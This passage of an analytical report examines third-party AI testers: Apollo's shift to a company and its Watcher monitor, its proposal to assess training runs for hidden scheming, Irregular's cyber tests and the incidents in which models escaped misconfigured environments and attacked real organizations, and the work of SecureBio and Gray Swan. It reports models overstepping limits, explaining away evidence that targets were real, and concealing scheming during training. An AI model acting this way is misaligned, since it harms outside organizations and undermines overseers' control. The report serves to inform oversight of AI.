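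Developers' demand for tests therefore does not seem to fully explain why interpretability research left Apollo. Revenue may still have had some influence, because scheming tests had paying customers and continued, while interpretability, the research Apollo had wanted to keep furthest from industry, left the organization.

### Becoming a company

Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. Until then it had operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles legal and financial affairs for smaller projects. Apollo said that market demand for its safety research and tests was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it at scale. It expected AI safety to become a large market and intended to help create it. The announcement did not include sales figures or identify the customers.

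The venture capital firm 50Y led the seed round, typically a young company's first investment. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. None of the named investors is a frontier developer, which is consistent with Apollo's conflict-of-interest rules. Apollo said more people wanted to invest than it had room for, but did not disclose how much it raised. The money was for product development, while philanthropy would continue to pay for part of Apollo's governance work and research.

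The product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software for their users. One part blocks dangerous actions or redirects the agent as it works, for instance if it is about to leak a password. Another analyses past activity to find out what went wrong. A separate monitoring team develops Watcher, with one group doing research and another building the product. By late 2026 Apollo claimed in *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* that Watcher was monitoring trillions of tokens a month for growing start-ups and multinational companies.

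The new company also had to buy the non-profit's intellectual property. Donors had paid for much of Apollo's early work, so a free transfer would have let investors benefit from charitable funding. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the property, and the company bought it at that price. Apollo did not publish the price, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was fair to the donors. Apollo had not decided the non-profit's future, but said the non-profit's remaining funds would go towards the same mission, perhaps to support research on scheming or to help the field of evaluations grow.

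To protect its mission, Apollo reserved some board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put the mission first. These include the third seat and, if the board grows that large, the sixth. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. He had been one of Apollo's three official advisers since 2024.

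The board had three seats in January 2026, so if each director has one vote, the other two can outvote Kokotajlo. On a board of six, the other four could likewise outvote two mission directors. The arrangement gives a mission director a clear duty to object and the standing to do it, but probably not the power to stop a decision. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

### Was the change a good idea?

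Apollo's strongest argument for becoming a company is its own history. It had spent two and a half years short of money, its leaders kept interrupting technical work to raise funds, and it lost staff to richer employers. In 2023 it estimated that a software engineer at Anthropic in London earned between £250,000 and £420,000 excluding shares, and that its own salaries were 2 to 10 times lower than those at the large developers. A company, unlike a charity, can raise capital from investors and offer employees shares.

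Selling software to ordinary businesses could also make Apollo less dependent on the companies whose models it tests. The hypothetical tester described earlier earns $4 million a year from four developers, including $2 million from one. To bring that developer's share below 15 percent, a common limit in other professions, the tester would need more than $13.3 million in total revenue. It could hardly earn another $9.3 million by testing more models, because there are so few developers, but a successful software product might bring that in. The tester would still depend on developers for access to their models.

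The founders themselves raised the main objection to becoming a company. In 2023 they were unsure whether reducing catastrophic risks was fully compatible with a for-profit company, and they thought regulators should choose auditors. Developers were still choosing their own testers when Apollo became a company. Marcus Abramovitch, one of Apollo's early supporters on Manifund, had said he would prefer a non-profit to a company selling audits and red-teaming. Apollo replied in its 2026 announcement that it had told its philanthropic funders from the beginning that a change was possible.

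METR's success with donors also weakens the claim that a non-profit cannot grow large enough, since it shows that a tester could pay for rapid growth with philanthropic money in 2026. However, Apollo could not have known in January how much METR would raise by August, and donors might not have been as generous to Apollo.

Watcher creates a different conflict of interest. Apollo tests models that power coding agents, and it sells Watcher to protect businesses from coding agents' mistakes. Frightening test results could help sales, which gives Apollo a reason to exaggerate problems, while its contracts with developers give it a reason to play them down. These pressures may not cancel out, because Apollo could be harsh about agents in general and gentle with a particular customer. Its investors may also want it to put its best people on Watcher, which has a far larger market than tests for a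 few developers.

Some of Apollo's publicity already shows how close it is to OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests. Its homepage carries praise from two OpenAI leaders, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who calls the two organizations' joint work on scheming "among the most consequential lines of research underway today". This does not show that Apollo's findings are biased, but it might reasonably worry a reader who wants an independent opinion on an OpenAI model.

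### Assessing the training as well as the model

In July 2026, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* argued that outsiders should examine how a developer trained a model as well as the finished model. No developer seems to have asked for this new kind of work. The proposal concerns post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and completes tasks.

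Apollo argues that testing a model during training might reveal evidence of scheming that has vanished by the time of release. To escape detection in its final form, a scheming model would have to time any serious misbehaviour well enough never to be caught, and its reasoning would have to be too obscure for testers to work out what it would do in other situations. Earlier in training, it might not yet be so careful or so hard to understand. Apollo admits that it is very uncertain about this, and that some scheming might stay hidden throughout.

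Suppose that halfway through training, a model starts writing that it should please its graders to protect its own goals. The developer notices and adds examples of better reasoning to the training data. By the end of training, the model's reasoning looks harmless. The extra examples may have removed the bad goals, or they may have taught the model to stop writing about them. A tester who saw only the final checkpoint could easily miss that there had ever been a problem.

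Apollo suggests three kinds of assessment to deal with this.

| Assessment | What the tester examines | What it might reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Versions of the model from different points in training, with raw chains of thought | Signs of scheming that appear and later disappear from view | Competitors could use large amounts of reasoning text to imitate the model |
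| Data inspection | Training examples, practice tasks, reward systems and the model's attempts at the tasks | Whether training actually rewarded scheming, and whether a single faulty dataset or a more general pressure caused it | The tester learns some of the developer's most valuable secrets |
| Process review | A log of the problems the developer noticed and what it changed in response | Whether repeated fixes could have taught the model to hide a problem | Nobody yet knows how much of this is acceptable |

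Developers could start checkpoint evaluations immediately by running a tester's questions on their own computers and returning the answers. Apollo would prefer direct access to the checkpoints so that a tester could follow up on anything strange. For data inspections, it proposes starting with an old training run whose secrets have lost some of their value. Developers could also share only the data used between two nearby checkpoints that behave very differently. Bulk data is fairly easy to protect because the tester can work on the developer's machines, with limits on what leaves them, but a two-sentence trade secret is harder to protect because the tester can't forget it.

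These assessments could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release, and delay is one of developers' main practical objections to testing just before launch. But testers can hardly learn to do this work until developers show them real training runs, and developers have little reason to show them to testers with no experience. Apollo hopes small joint projects will build both skill and trust.

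Apollo argues in the proposal that outsiders are most needed in the cases developers have the least incentive to investigate. It doubts that a second look at training would save developers money by catching errors early, because developers already have good reason to find faults that make their models less useful, and they know their own systems far better than outsiders could. But a model that schemes without showing it in the finished product doesn't cause this kind of commercial problem, so a busy team may never look for it.

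This is a good argument for outside assessment, but it creates a problem for a company that hopes to sell it, because developers with little reason to look also have little reason to pay. Apollo relies on developers' need for credibility, since it does not expect the law to require these assessments in time. Rivals and governments cannot check a developer's claims about its own training without seeing its secrets, but an outsider could inspect the secrets and report only the conclusion. This might interest a developer under public pressure, but probably not one that expects embarrassing findings.

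Apollo has an interest in the proposal, since it intends to carry out such assessments itself. But it chose an argument that makes the service harder to sell, which suggests that its research was still somewhat independent of its customers six months after it became a company. OpenAI was willing to try something similar. In November 2026, Apollo described a four-month pilot there in which six evaluators covered training, OpenAI's tests and its internal use of models.

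## Irregular: a venture-funded company with developers as customers

Apollo relied on charitable grants for more than two years before it took investors' money. Irregular, which tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, already had venture capital and paying customers when it launched publicly in September 2025. Less than a year later, its customers began to disclose that their models had attacked real organizations during Irregular's tests, because an error had left the test environments open to the internet.

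### From Pattern Labs to Irregular

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the company in Israel in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Lahav had been an AI researcher at IBM, and Nevo had led AI projects at Google Research. They met through competitive debating, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*.

Lahav told the newspaper in 2025 that "a new market" was opening up. A year later, in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, Nevo said the founders had started from the premise that AI systems would soon be powerful and autonomous, and that someone needed to work out how to guard against the risks. The founders may well have had both reasons. But they gave these accounts after the company had customers and investors, so the accounts are weak evidence of what the founders expected in 2023.

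The company raised its $80 million in two rounds. Sequoia Capital, a large venture capital firm, invested $30 million in the first. A few weeks later, it joined Redpoint Ventures, Swish Ventures and several individuals in a second round of about $50 million. The company announced the funding and its new name, Irregular, on 17 September 2025. It had 25 employees and, according to Irregular (2025), annual revenue in the millions. The announcement did not include a valuation, but CNBC put it at $450 million, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

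The founders told Calcalist that OpenAI and Anthropic were already paying customers, so demand from developers probably helped attract the investors, whatever part it played in the company's founding.

### What Irregular sells

Irregular's main service is testing how much of a cyberattack a model can carry out in a simulated computer network. In one scenario, the model has to help a malicious employee get confidential data from a company's database. It must explore the company's systems, reach and extract the data, and avoid detection. Irregular also tests how well models resist attacks on themselves.

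Before a release, Irregular usually runs thousands of simulations on at least two models, the new one and a baseline. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the typical turnaround as 48 to 72 hours. That is even shorter than the week or so outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

The company has also developed SOLVE, a framework for scoring the difficulty of cyber challenges. Two models that solve the same number of challenges could pose very different risks if only one can solve the hard ones. When Irregular tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the models sometimes found a key piece of information and then ignored it. They could not solve the hard challenges, and Irregular concluded that neither model posed a significant risk as a tool for cyberattacks.

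Irregular says that OpenAI's system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 cite its evaluations. OpenAI has separately named the company as a tester of o3 and approved its report on GPT-5. Some longer lists of its work are less reliable. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* adds GPT-4, which Irregular's own launch statement, *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, does not mention. The press release has "GPT-4 o3" with no comma, which may explain the extra model. Irregular claims only that Anthropic used SOLVE to assess Claude 4's cyber risks, so Anthropic may have run those tests itself.

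Researchers at Google DeepMind used Irregular's platform for a paper on AI cyberattack abilities, according to the launch statement. Irregular may therefore be the unnamed third party that helped Google build its capture-the-flag challenges.

Irregular's business also includes security advice. It wrote a paper with Anthropic on protecting model weights and users' data while a model is running, and another with RAND on preventing the theft of weights. By September 2026 it was also helping developers train their models to be safer, Nevo told Globes. This creates a conflict of interest, because Irregular may later test models it helped train. Apollo took on a similar conflict with its anti-scheming research.

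### What the investors paid for

If Irregular's revenue was $5 million in 2025, its $450 million valuation was 90 times revenue. At $9 million, the multiple was still 50, so investors were paying mainly for customers that Irregular did not yet have.

At an early meeting with Sequoia, Lahav predicted that AI would soon get past ordinary security software by itself, then showed an AI agent doing it in a test environment. Sequoia thought that working inside the leading AI companies let Irregular see such changes before others could. Sequoia described the market for AI security as "nascent" outside large or cloud-based companies, and expected Irregular's work to protect other businesses later.

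Investors were therefore paying partly for Irregular's early access to models. If a developer stopped sharing its unreleased models, Irregular would lose a fee and some of the advance knowledge that was supposed to attract later customers.

Growth on this scale would be hard to achieve by testing models for developers alone. In September 2026, the company was seeking more money at a $1.5 billion valuation, more than three times its reported 2025 valuation, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026). Corma, another Israeli AI security company backed by Sequoia, has recurring revenue in the tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Globes' *Defensive AI agents co Corma raises $125m at $1b valuation*. If that means $30 million, investors valued Corma at about 33 times its revenue when they valued it at $1 billion. At the same multiple, Irregular would need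 $45 million a year to justify its $1.5 billion valuation, or $9 million from each of five developers.

Corma sells defensive AI agents to large companies in health care, finance, energy and other industries, so it has far more potential customers than Irregular. Most of those companies have no unreleased model to test, so to sell to them, Irregular would probably have to turn what it learns from developers into a product, such as software that protects them from AI-driven attacks. It would then compete with Corma and established security firms, and early access to models would be only one advantage among several. Governments could also buy more tests, and Britain's already works with Irregular, but there are few governments, just as there are few developers.

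### Models that reached real organizations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* wrongly linked all the incidents known at the time to Irregular, which had no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's disclosure did prompt Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents.

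Anthropic began reviewing its cyber test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the review covered 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems while using Irregular's test environments.

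Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into a third organization's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

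Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that a model had exploited a real website because its domain matched the name of a fictional target. Here too, the instructions had ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had allowed it. OpenAI said the model had used a basic weakness, not a sophisticated escape.

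Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular. Meta confirmed that its evaluator had given its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access through a misconfiguration, and that the model had exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that Meta had not confirmed a press report that the model altered the company's systems. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

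Google followed in September. Globes reported that a Gemini model had broken into a real company whose name was similar to that of its fictional target. In another case, a model found login details and tried to use them against two more companies. Google said the attacks had stopped before they caused any harm.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cyber tests, and found no other case as serious. Irregular had built the environments for all four of Anthropic's incidents.

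### Irregular's reply

Irregular published its main reply in mid-August. It said that its customers' disclosures all concerned the same issue, which it had fixed before the first disclosure. The issue came from a single scenario, in which engineers had failed to notice that a fictional company's name matched a little-known real domain. Irregular had no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data.

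Parts of this account are hard to reconcile with what Irregular's customers reported. Anthropic described a different scenario for each of the three incidents it disclosed in July, and only one involved the matching name. Lahav later gave Globes an explanation that fits better, saying that one configuration error had affected a single operating environment, which Irregular used in multiple settings. Irregular also said it had waited for public comments from all the relevant customers, but Google did not disclose its incident until about a month later.

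Irregular said the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That is consistent with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, but a rate this low is less reassuring when a tester runs thousands of simulations per model. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000 and Irregular ran 5,000 simulations for each of four developers, it could expect about one incident.

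The volume of data also made the incidents harder to find. A record of a cyber test is full of attacks, because attacking is the model's task. Ordinary security software flags nearly all the recorded activity, so a reviewer has to pick out the few actions aimed at real targets.

### Who was responsible

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular saw the mistake because they had not shared enough information for either to have a complete description of the test. Anthropic believed the environment had no internet access. Nevo said that Irregular could not see Anthropic's instructions telling its models this, and that those instructions contributed to the attack involving the software package. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and acknowledged that both could have checked the connection or monitored the tests more closely. Developers and testers do have good reasons to keep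 secrets from each other.

At a conference in November, Lahav blamed the problem on time pressure and human error, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Time pressure probably did make mistakes more likely, and a customer that wants thousands of simulations within three days is partly responsible for it. Lahav also said that Irregular fixed the problem on the day it happened. He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of it, since Anthropic's earliest known incident was in January.

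The UK AI Security Institute's experience suggests that commercial deadlines are not the whole explanation. In July the institute, a government body, found 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, whereas Anthropic's January incident in Irregular's environments went unrecognized until August.

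The models' behaviour was also at fault. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but after a longer investigation it concluded that its models had explained away evidence that their internet access was real and had pursued their task recklessly. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models.

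Irregular had said that the matching-name incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because most frontier models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. This is a reasonable point about ability, but it does not explain why some models stopped when they recognized a real target and others continued. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents, but it would also have hidden this difference.

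METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information.

### One supplier, several developers

Irregular's customers compete with one another, but they shared a supplier, so one error affected four of them. Having several customers normally protects a business against losing any one of them, but much less so when one mistake can damage its standing with all of them in the same month.

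Sharing a supplier also had an advantage, because once Anthropic had warned Irregular, the company could look for the same fault in its work for other developers and tell them about it. If each company had hired a different tester with a similar fault, OpenAI and Meta might have taken longer to find theirs.

In response, Anthropic briefly paused its own cyber evaluations and kept external ones on hold for longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced on 31 August that external tests had resumed, less than six weeks after the halt began. The pause applied to outside cyber tests of unreleased models in general, so testers that had made no mistake may also have lost work. Even a short pause could be expensive for a tester whose income depends on a few large releases.

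Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. Several of these practices correspond closely to what went wrong in Irregular's environments.

| What went wrong | What Anthropic now asks of testers |
|---|---|
| Test machines could reach the internet when Anthropic thought they could not | Block internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation |
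| Instructions told the model it had no internet access, but set no limits on its targets | Tell the model not to use the internet, and list which targets and actions are allowed |
| Models that could not reach their intended target looked for others | Confirm beforehand that the task is solvable in principle |
| Nobody noticed the intrusions while they were happening | Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and stop any run that leaves the permitted scope |

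Before the evaluation starts, testers should also have the model try to break out of the test environment under close supervision. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will first work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond what the test allows.

These precautions are sensible, but a tester must pay for them whether it examines one model or twenty. A company with $80 million can build live monitoring more easily than a new group with a small grant. An error by the best-funded private cyber tester may therefore have made it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market.

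### Irregular since the incidents

Irregular disabled the scenario with the matching name and reviewed its records. It has expanded human review of what models do in its tests and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security. It also plans to agree on the details of each test with customers in writing and to check fictional names before each run, because someone could register a matching domain after engineers choose the name.

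Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tests until it had a new way to contain them. This may make some tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Irregular argues that a model without internet access may appear less dangerous than it is. Nevo admitted in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* that Irregular and the developers still needed to research tools to prevent damage.

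The company promised an open white paper on safe cyber testing, and OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular published an 11,000-word essay in August, but Bloomberg noted that it was about the future of AI security, not the specifics of the error. As of early November, Lahav had disclosed few technical details, which makes it difficult for other testers to learn from the mistake.

There is little sign that the incidents hurt Irregular commercially. Nevo said in September that Irregular had lost no clients, that its work with the leading developers had grown over the past year, and that more people were applying for jobs. The company had 50 employees, twice as many as a year earlier. Nevo has an interest in saying this, but OpenAI and Anthropic also said publicly that they would continue to work with the company. The funding round at $1.5 billion was not final when Globes reported it, but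 investors were at least willing to discuss a much higher price two months after the first disclosures.

Developers may have stayed with Irregular because qualified testers are scarce and a replacement would need time to build its own tests. Some may also have thought that the error was easy to correct, or that Irregular would now be more careful than a tester that had never had such a failure.

The developers' requirements are the main outside check on how safely Irregular runs its tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that no independent regulator inspects these test environments. The companies have also not disclosed how their contracts divide liability, so outsiders do not know who would pay if a model under test seriously harmed an organization that had not agreed to take part.

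## Specialist testers in biology, misuse safeguards and model welfare

Developers also buy narrower kinds of expertise, some of which were much more common than others before developers wanted them. Biosecurity already had consultancies and government clients. University researchers had studied attacks on AI systems for years, but few businesses paid for that knowledge. Model welfare, the study of whether an AI system has interests that matter morally, had only a handful of researchers. A developer's money or access probably matters most to testers with few other clients.

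### Biology before AI

SecureBio is a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. According to Longterm Wiki, one of its two divisions monitors wastewater for pathogens and the other tests AI models. The monitoring team sequences all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect an outbreak that nobody was looking for. The monitoring was under way by 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it did not start in response to developers' demand for tests.

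Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with an even longer history, had advised the US government on biological risks for years. In 2016 it completed a study for the National Institutes of Health of experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Anthropic brought it in to test Claude in 2023, and Deloitte bought the firm in 2024 and has continued this kind of work. *SecureBio*, a digest of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science as joint developers of a set of long virology tasks. Anthropic was hiring experts who already had a profession and other customers.

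### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), measures how well a model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. SecureBio published it in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 expert virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions. Many include a photograph or microscope image. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, but someone who can fix a failing vaccine experiment could use the same skill to do harm.

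Writers with the right experience are hard to find. In a notice for one question-writing project, SecureBio required at least a year of graduate-level laboratory research and paid by the question. It also offered $200 for referring a specialist who wrote at least five questions good enough to keep.

A VCT question can have several correct answers, and a respondent gets credit only for choosing all of them and nothing else. If a question lists five true-or-false statements, a random guesser has a 1 in 32 (about 3 percent) chance of getting it right. An expert's score of 20 percent is therefore much better than guessing, though it would be worse than guessing on an ordinary four-option test.

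The virologists who took the test could use the internet and answered only questions in their own specialties. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that they scored an average of 22.1 percent, compared with 43.8 percent for OpenAI's o3. On the questions each expert had answered, o3 outscored 94 percent of the experts.

By November 2026 the benchmark had 279 questions, 172 of which required images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives newer scores on the remaining 107.

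| Who took the test | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, 2025 | Those in their own specialties | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's o3, 2025 | Full test | 43.8% |
| Expert virologists | Text-only subset | 21.1% |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Text-only subset | 50.5% |
| Beam, 2026 | Text-only subset | 52.1% |

With 107 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 107) ≈ 0.048), so the gap between Kimi K3 and Beam could easily be chance. Both models' lead over the experts is far too large to be chance. The comparison with o3 is less certain because o3 also had to interpret images.

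OpenAI has used a different set of SecureBio questions. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on 350 questions that SecureBio had kept private. The average human score on that set was 40 percent, so its results are not comparable with published VCT scores. SecureBio reported in 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, a newer closed model, exceeded every expert score on its fixed-question biology tests.

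These scores show that models have useful laboratory knowledge, but not that a novice could use it to make a virus. In *SecureBio AI*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who lead SecureBio's AI work, call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question. SecureBio now also tests models on whole tasks. In one of these tests, models could use AI protein-design tools but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a project with many steps. A laboratory trial described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* could provide better evidence on novices. It compares beginners who have help from an AI model with beginners who have only the internet.

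The developers helped pay for VCT through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which supported it from the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as contributors to the fund, along with philanthropic donors. Philanthropic funding also supported SecureBio's AI work directly, including a $37,000 grant listed in Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*.

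The grant is evidence that developers' money influenced what SecureBio built, although a pooled fund gives any one company less control than a contract would. VCT then strengthened the case for buying more of SecureBio's work by showing that models already on sale had outperformed the experts months before anyone could confirm it, which is a good argument for testing future models before release.

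### What developers buy from SecureBio

SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025. According to Mueller and Donoughe, it licensed its tests to several developers, measured how well human experts did on them, and assessed models before release. It also gave developers lists of dangerous biological topics and datasets to help them remove harmful material from their models' training data.

These filtering materials are the clearest sign of developers' influence on SecureBio's agenda, because only a company that trains models can use them. They also mean that SecureBio, like Irregular and Apollo, may later test a model it helped make safer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in system cards, but this is weaker evidence of influence, because a developer can cite a test it didn't request or pay for.

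SecureBio asks developers to cover its costs for some assessments and takes no money for others, but never accepts funding that depends on results. It discloses this in its public reports, along with which versions of the model it could use. Readers therefore learn more about the arrangement than they normally would under OpenAI's confidential supplier terms.

OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for assessing GPT-5.5. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. At the same time, the OpenAI Foundation was considering a grant to SecureBio's monitoring team. The foundation is a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the company, and their boards are almost identical.

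SecureBio still published several concerns about GPT-5.5. The most serious was that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then gave closely related information that would serve the same purpose. The foundation later awarded the monitoring team $17.2 million. The two teams have separate leaders and budgets, and the critical report is good evidence that the pending grant did not stop SecureBio from publishing bad news. It is weaker evidence that SecureBio's criticism is not softening gradually over many reports, which would be hard for anyone to notice, including SecureBio.

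SecureBio's own biologists also questioned GPT-5.6 Sol at length. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* concludes that the model gave experts meaningful help with research that others could misuse, but still needed human judgment. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group.

Governments are now customers too. SecureBio will supply VCT and write new tests under a three-year European Commission contract that it won with a group of other organizations. It also has a research contract with the US government's CAISI. These contracts should make SecureBio less dependent on developers for income.

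### Gray Swan and paid attacks on safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block them. Testers try to defeat these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something forbidden. They also use prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model reads. Irregular mainly measures how well a model can carry out attacks, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs mainly test how well it resists them.

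Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Two of its founders, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, had spent more than a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack, according to the company press release *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). The directory entry *Gray Swan AI* dates the company to 2024 and puts its first funding round at about $5.5 million. In October that year, Gray Swan (2024) described itself as protecting models for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

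Developers were therefore among Gray Swan's early customers, but the founders' research came first. Demand more clearly influenced what the company built. In Informa Connect's conference profile *Gray Swan AI*, the company says it began by attacking models for developers and that this work led it to create the Arena, its public red-teaming contest.

In a typical paid contest, the organizer chooses models and lists rules they must not break. Participants try to make a model break one, and human or automated judges decide which attempts succeeded. The winners receive prizes, and the developer receives records of the attacks, which it can use to retrain the model or improve its filters. A contest can find weaknesses that a small team would miss because participants approach the problem in different ways and have a financial reason to keep trying. But the share of attempts that succeed is a poor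 estimate of how often the model would break the rules in ordinary use, since most customers are not trying to make it do so.

Gray Swan also sells Shade, an AI agent that automatically tries known attack strategies on a customer's model. Automation makes it easy to repeat attacks, so a safeguard that stops 99.5 percent of attempts may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If the attempts are independent, 200 of them have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

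Gray Swan uses attack records from the contest to train Shade and also Cygnal, a product that blocks dangerous behaviour as it happens. By May 2026, more than 15,000 people had taken part and produced over a million of these records. Gray Swan had more than 20 customers and had just raised $40 million, partly to expand sales. Like Irregular, it can use what it learns from a few developers to sell to a much larger group of businesses. It also has the same conflict of interest as Apollo, because alarming test results could help it sell protection.

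The press release says that 11 recent system cards cite Gray Swan, which is evidence that developers value its tests. But the company's own account of the Arena is much better evidence than these citations that selling to developers changed its plans.

### Kolter's roles at Gray Swan and OpenAI

Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, a Gray Swan customer, and chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee. He discloses both positions on his website, where he calls himself Gray Swan's chief technical advisor. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists him as chief scientist, which sounds like a more active role. The moderator of *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, a public event, also introduced him as a Gray Swan founder and OpenAI board member.

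The chair of OpenAI's safety committee is also a co-founder of Gray Swan, and the two roles could conflict. He may benefit if OpenAI buys more tests from Gray Swan, and his committee work may require him to consider results that his own company produced. He could also find it awkward if Gray Swan published a harsh report on a model that his committee had overseen.

There is a reasonable case for having him in both roles, since few people know as much about attacks on language models and a safety committee needs that knowledge. The conflict of interest remains even though he has disclosed it. How serious it is depends largely on whether he stays out of OpenAI's decisions about Gray Swan's contracts and findings. Apollo's conflict-of-interest rules require a similar separation.

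### Haize Labs moves away from developers

Leonard Tang started Haize Labs in 2024. The founding team turned down doctoral places at Stanford to start the company. Six months later, Anthropic, AI21 and Scale AI were using its safety tools, according to its job notice *Research Intern, Fundamental Safety Tooling for LLMs*. In August 2024 it raised $12.5 million from the venture capital firm General Catalyst, according to *Haize Labs*, a summary on the jobs site Simplify.

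Early use by well-known developers probably made Haize more attractive to investors, but it does not show that a developer's request prompted Tang to start the company.

Haize soon also sold software for testing and monitoring AI to large companies. *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Nichols, 2026) lists Air Canada, Deloitte, Anthropic and OpenAI among those it helped. In September 2026 Beacon Software, a Toronto company that buys niche software businesses, announced that it had bought Haize. *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Tang's team will become Beacon's research group and that he will lead the AI system Beacon provides to its 45 companies.

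Beacon did not disclose the price, so outsiders cannot tell whether Haize was succeeding or struggling when it was sold. Demand from frontier developers helped Haize get started, but the team that once tested safeguards for them will now spend much of its time on software for campgrounds and construction companies.

### Eleos and the welfare of Claude

Eleos AI Research is a nonprofit that studies AI consciousness and welfare. It launched in 2024, before Anthropic announced its model welfare programme in spring 2025. The executive director, the philosopher Robert Long, was working on AI consciousness before Eleos launched. According to MATS, the managing director, Rosie Campbell, previously worked at OpenAI on policy issues such as tests for dangerous abilities.

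Anthropic gave Eleos access to Claude Opus 4 before its release. The model's system card was Anthropic's first to include a welfare assessment. According to NYU's (2025) notice for a discussion with both organizations, Anthropic ran its own evaluations and Eleos ran external ones. Both sets of evaluations used interviews with the model and observations of its behaviour to find out what it appeared to prefer. It is unclear whether Anthropic paid Eleos for this work.

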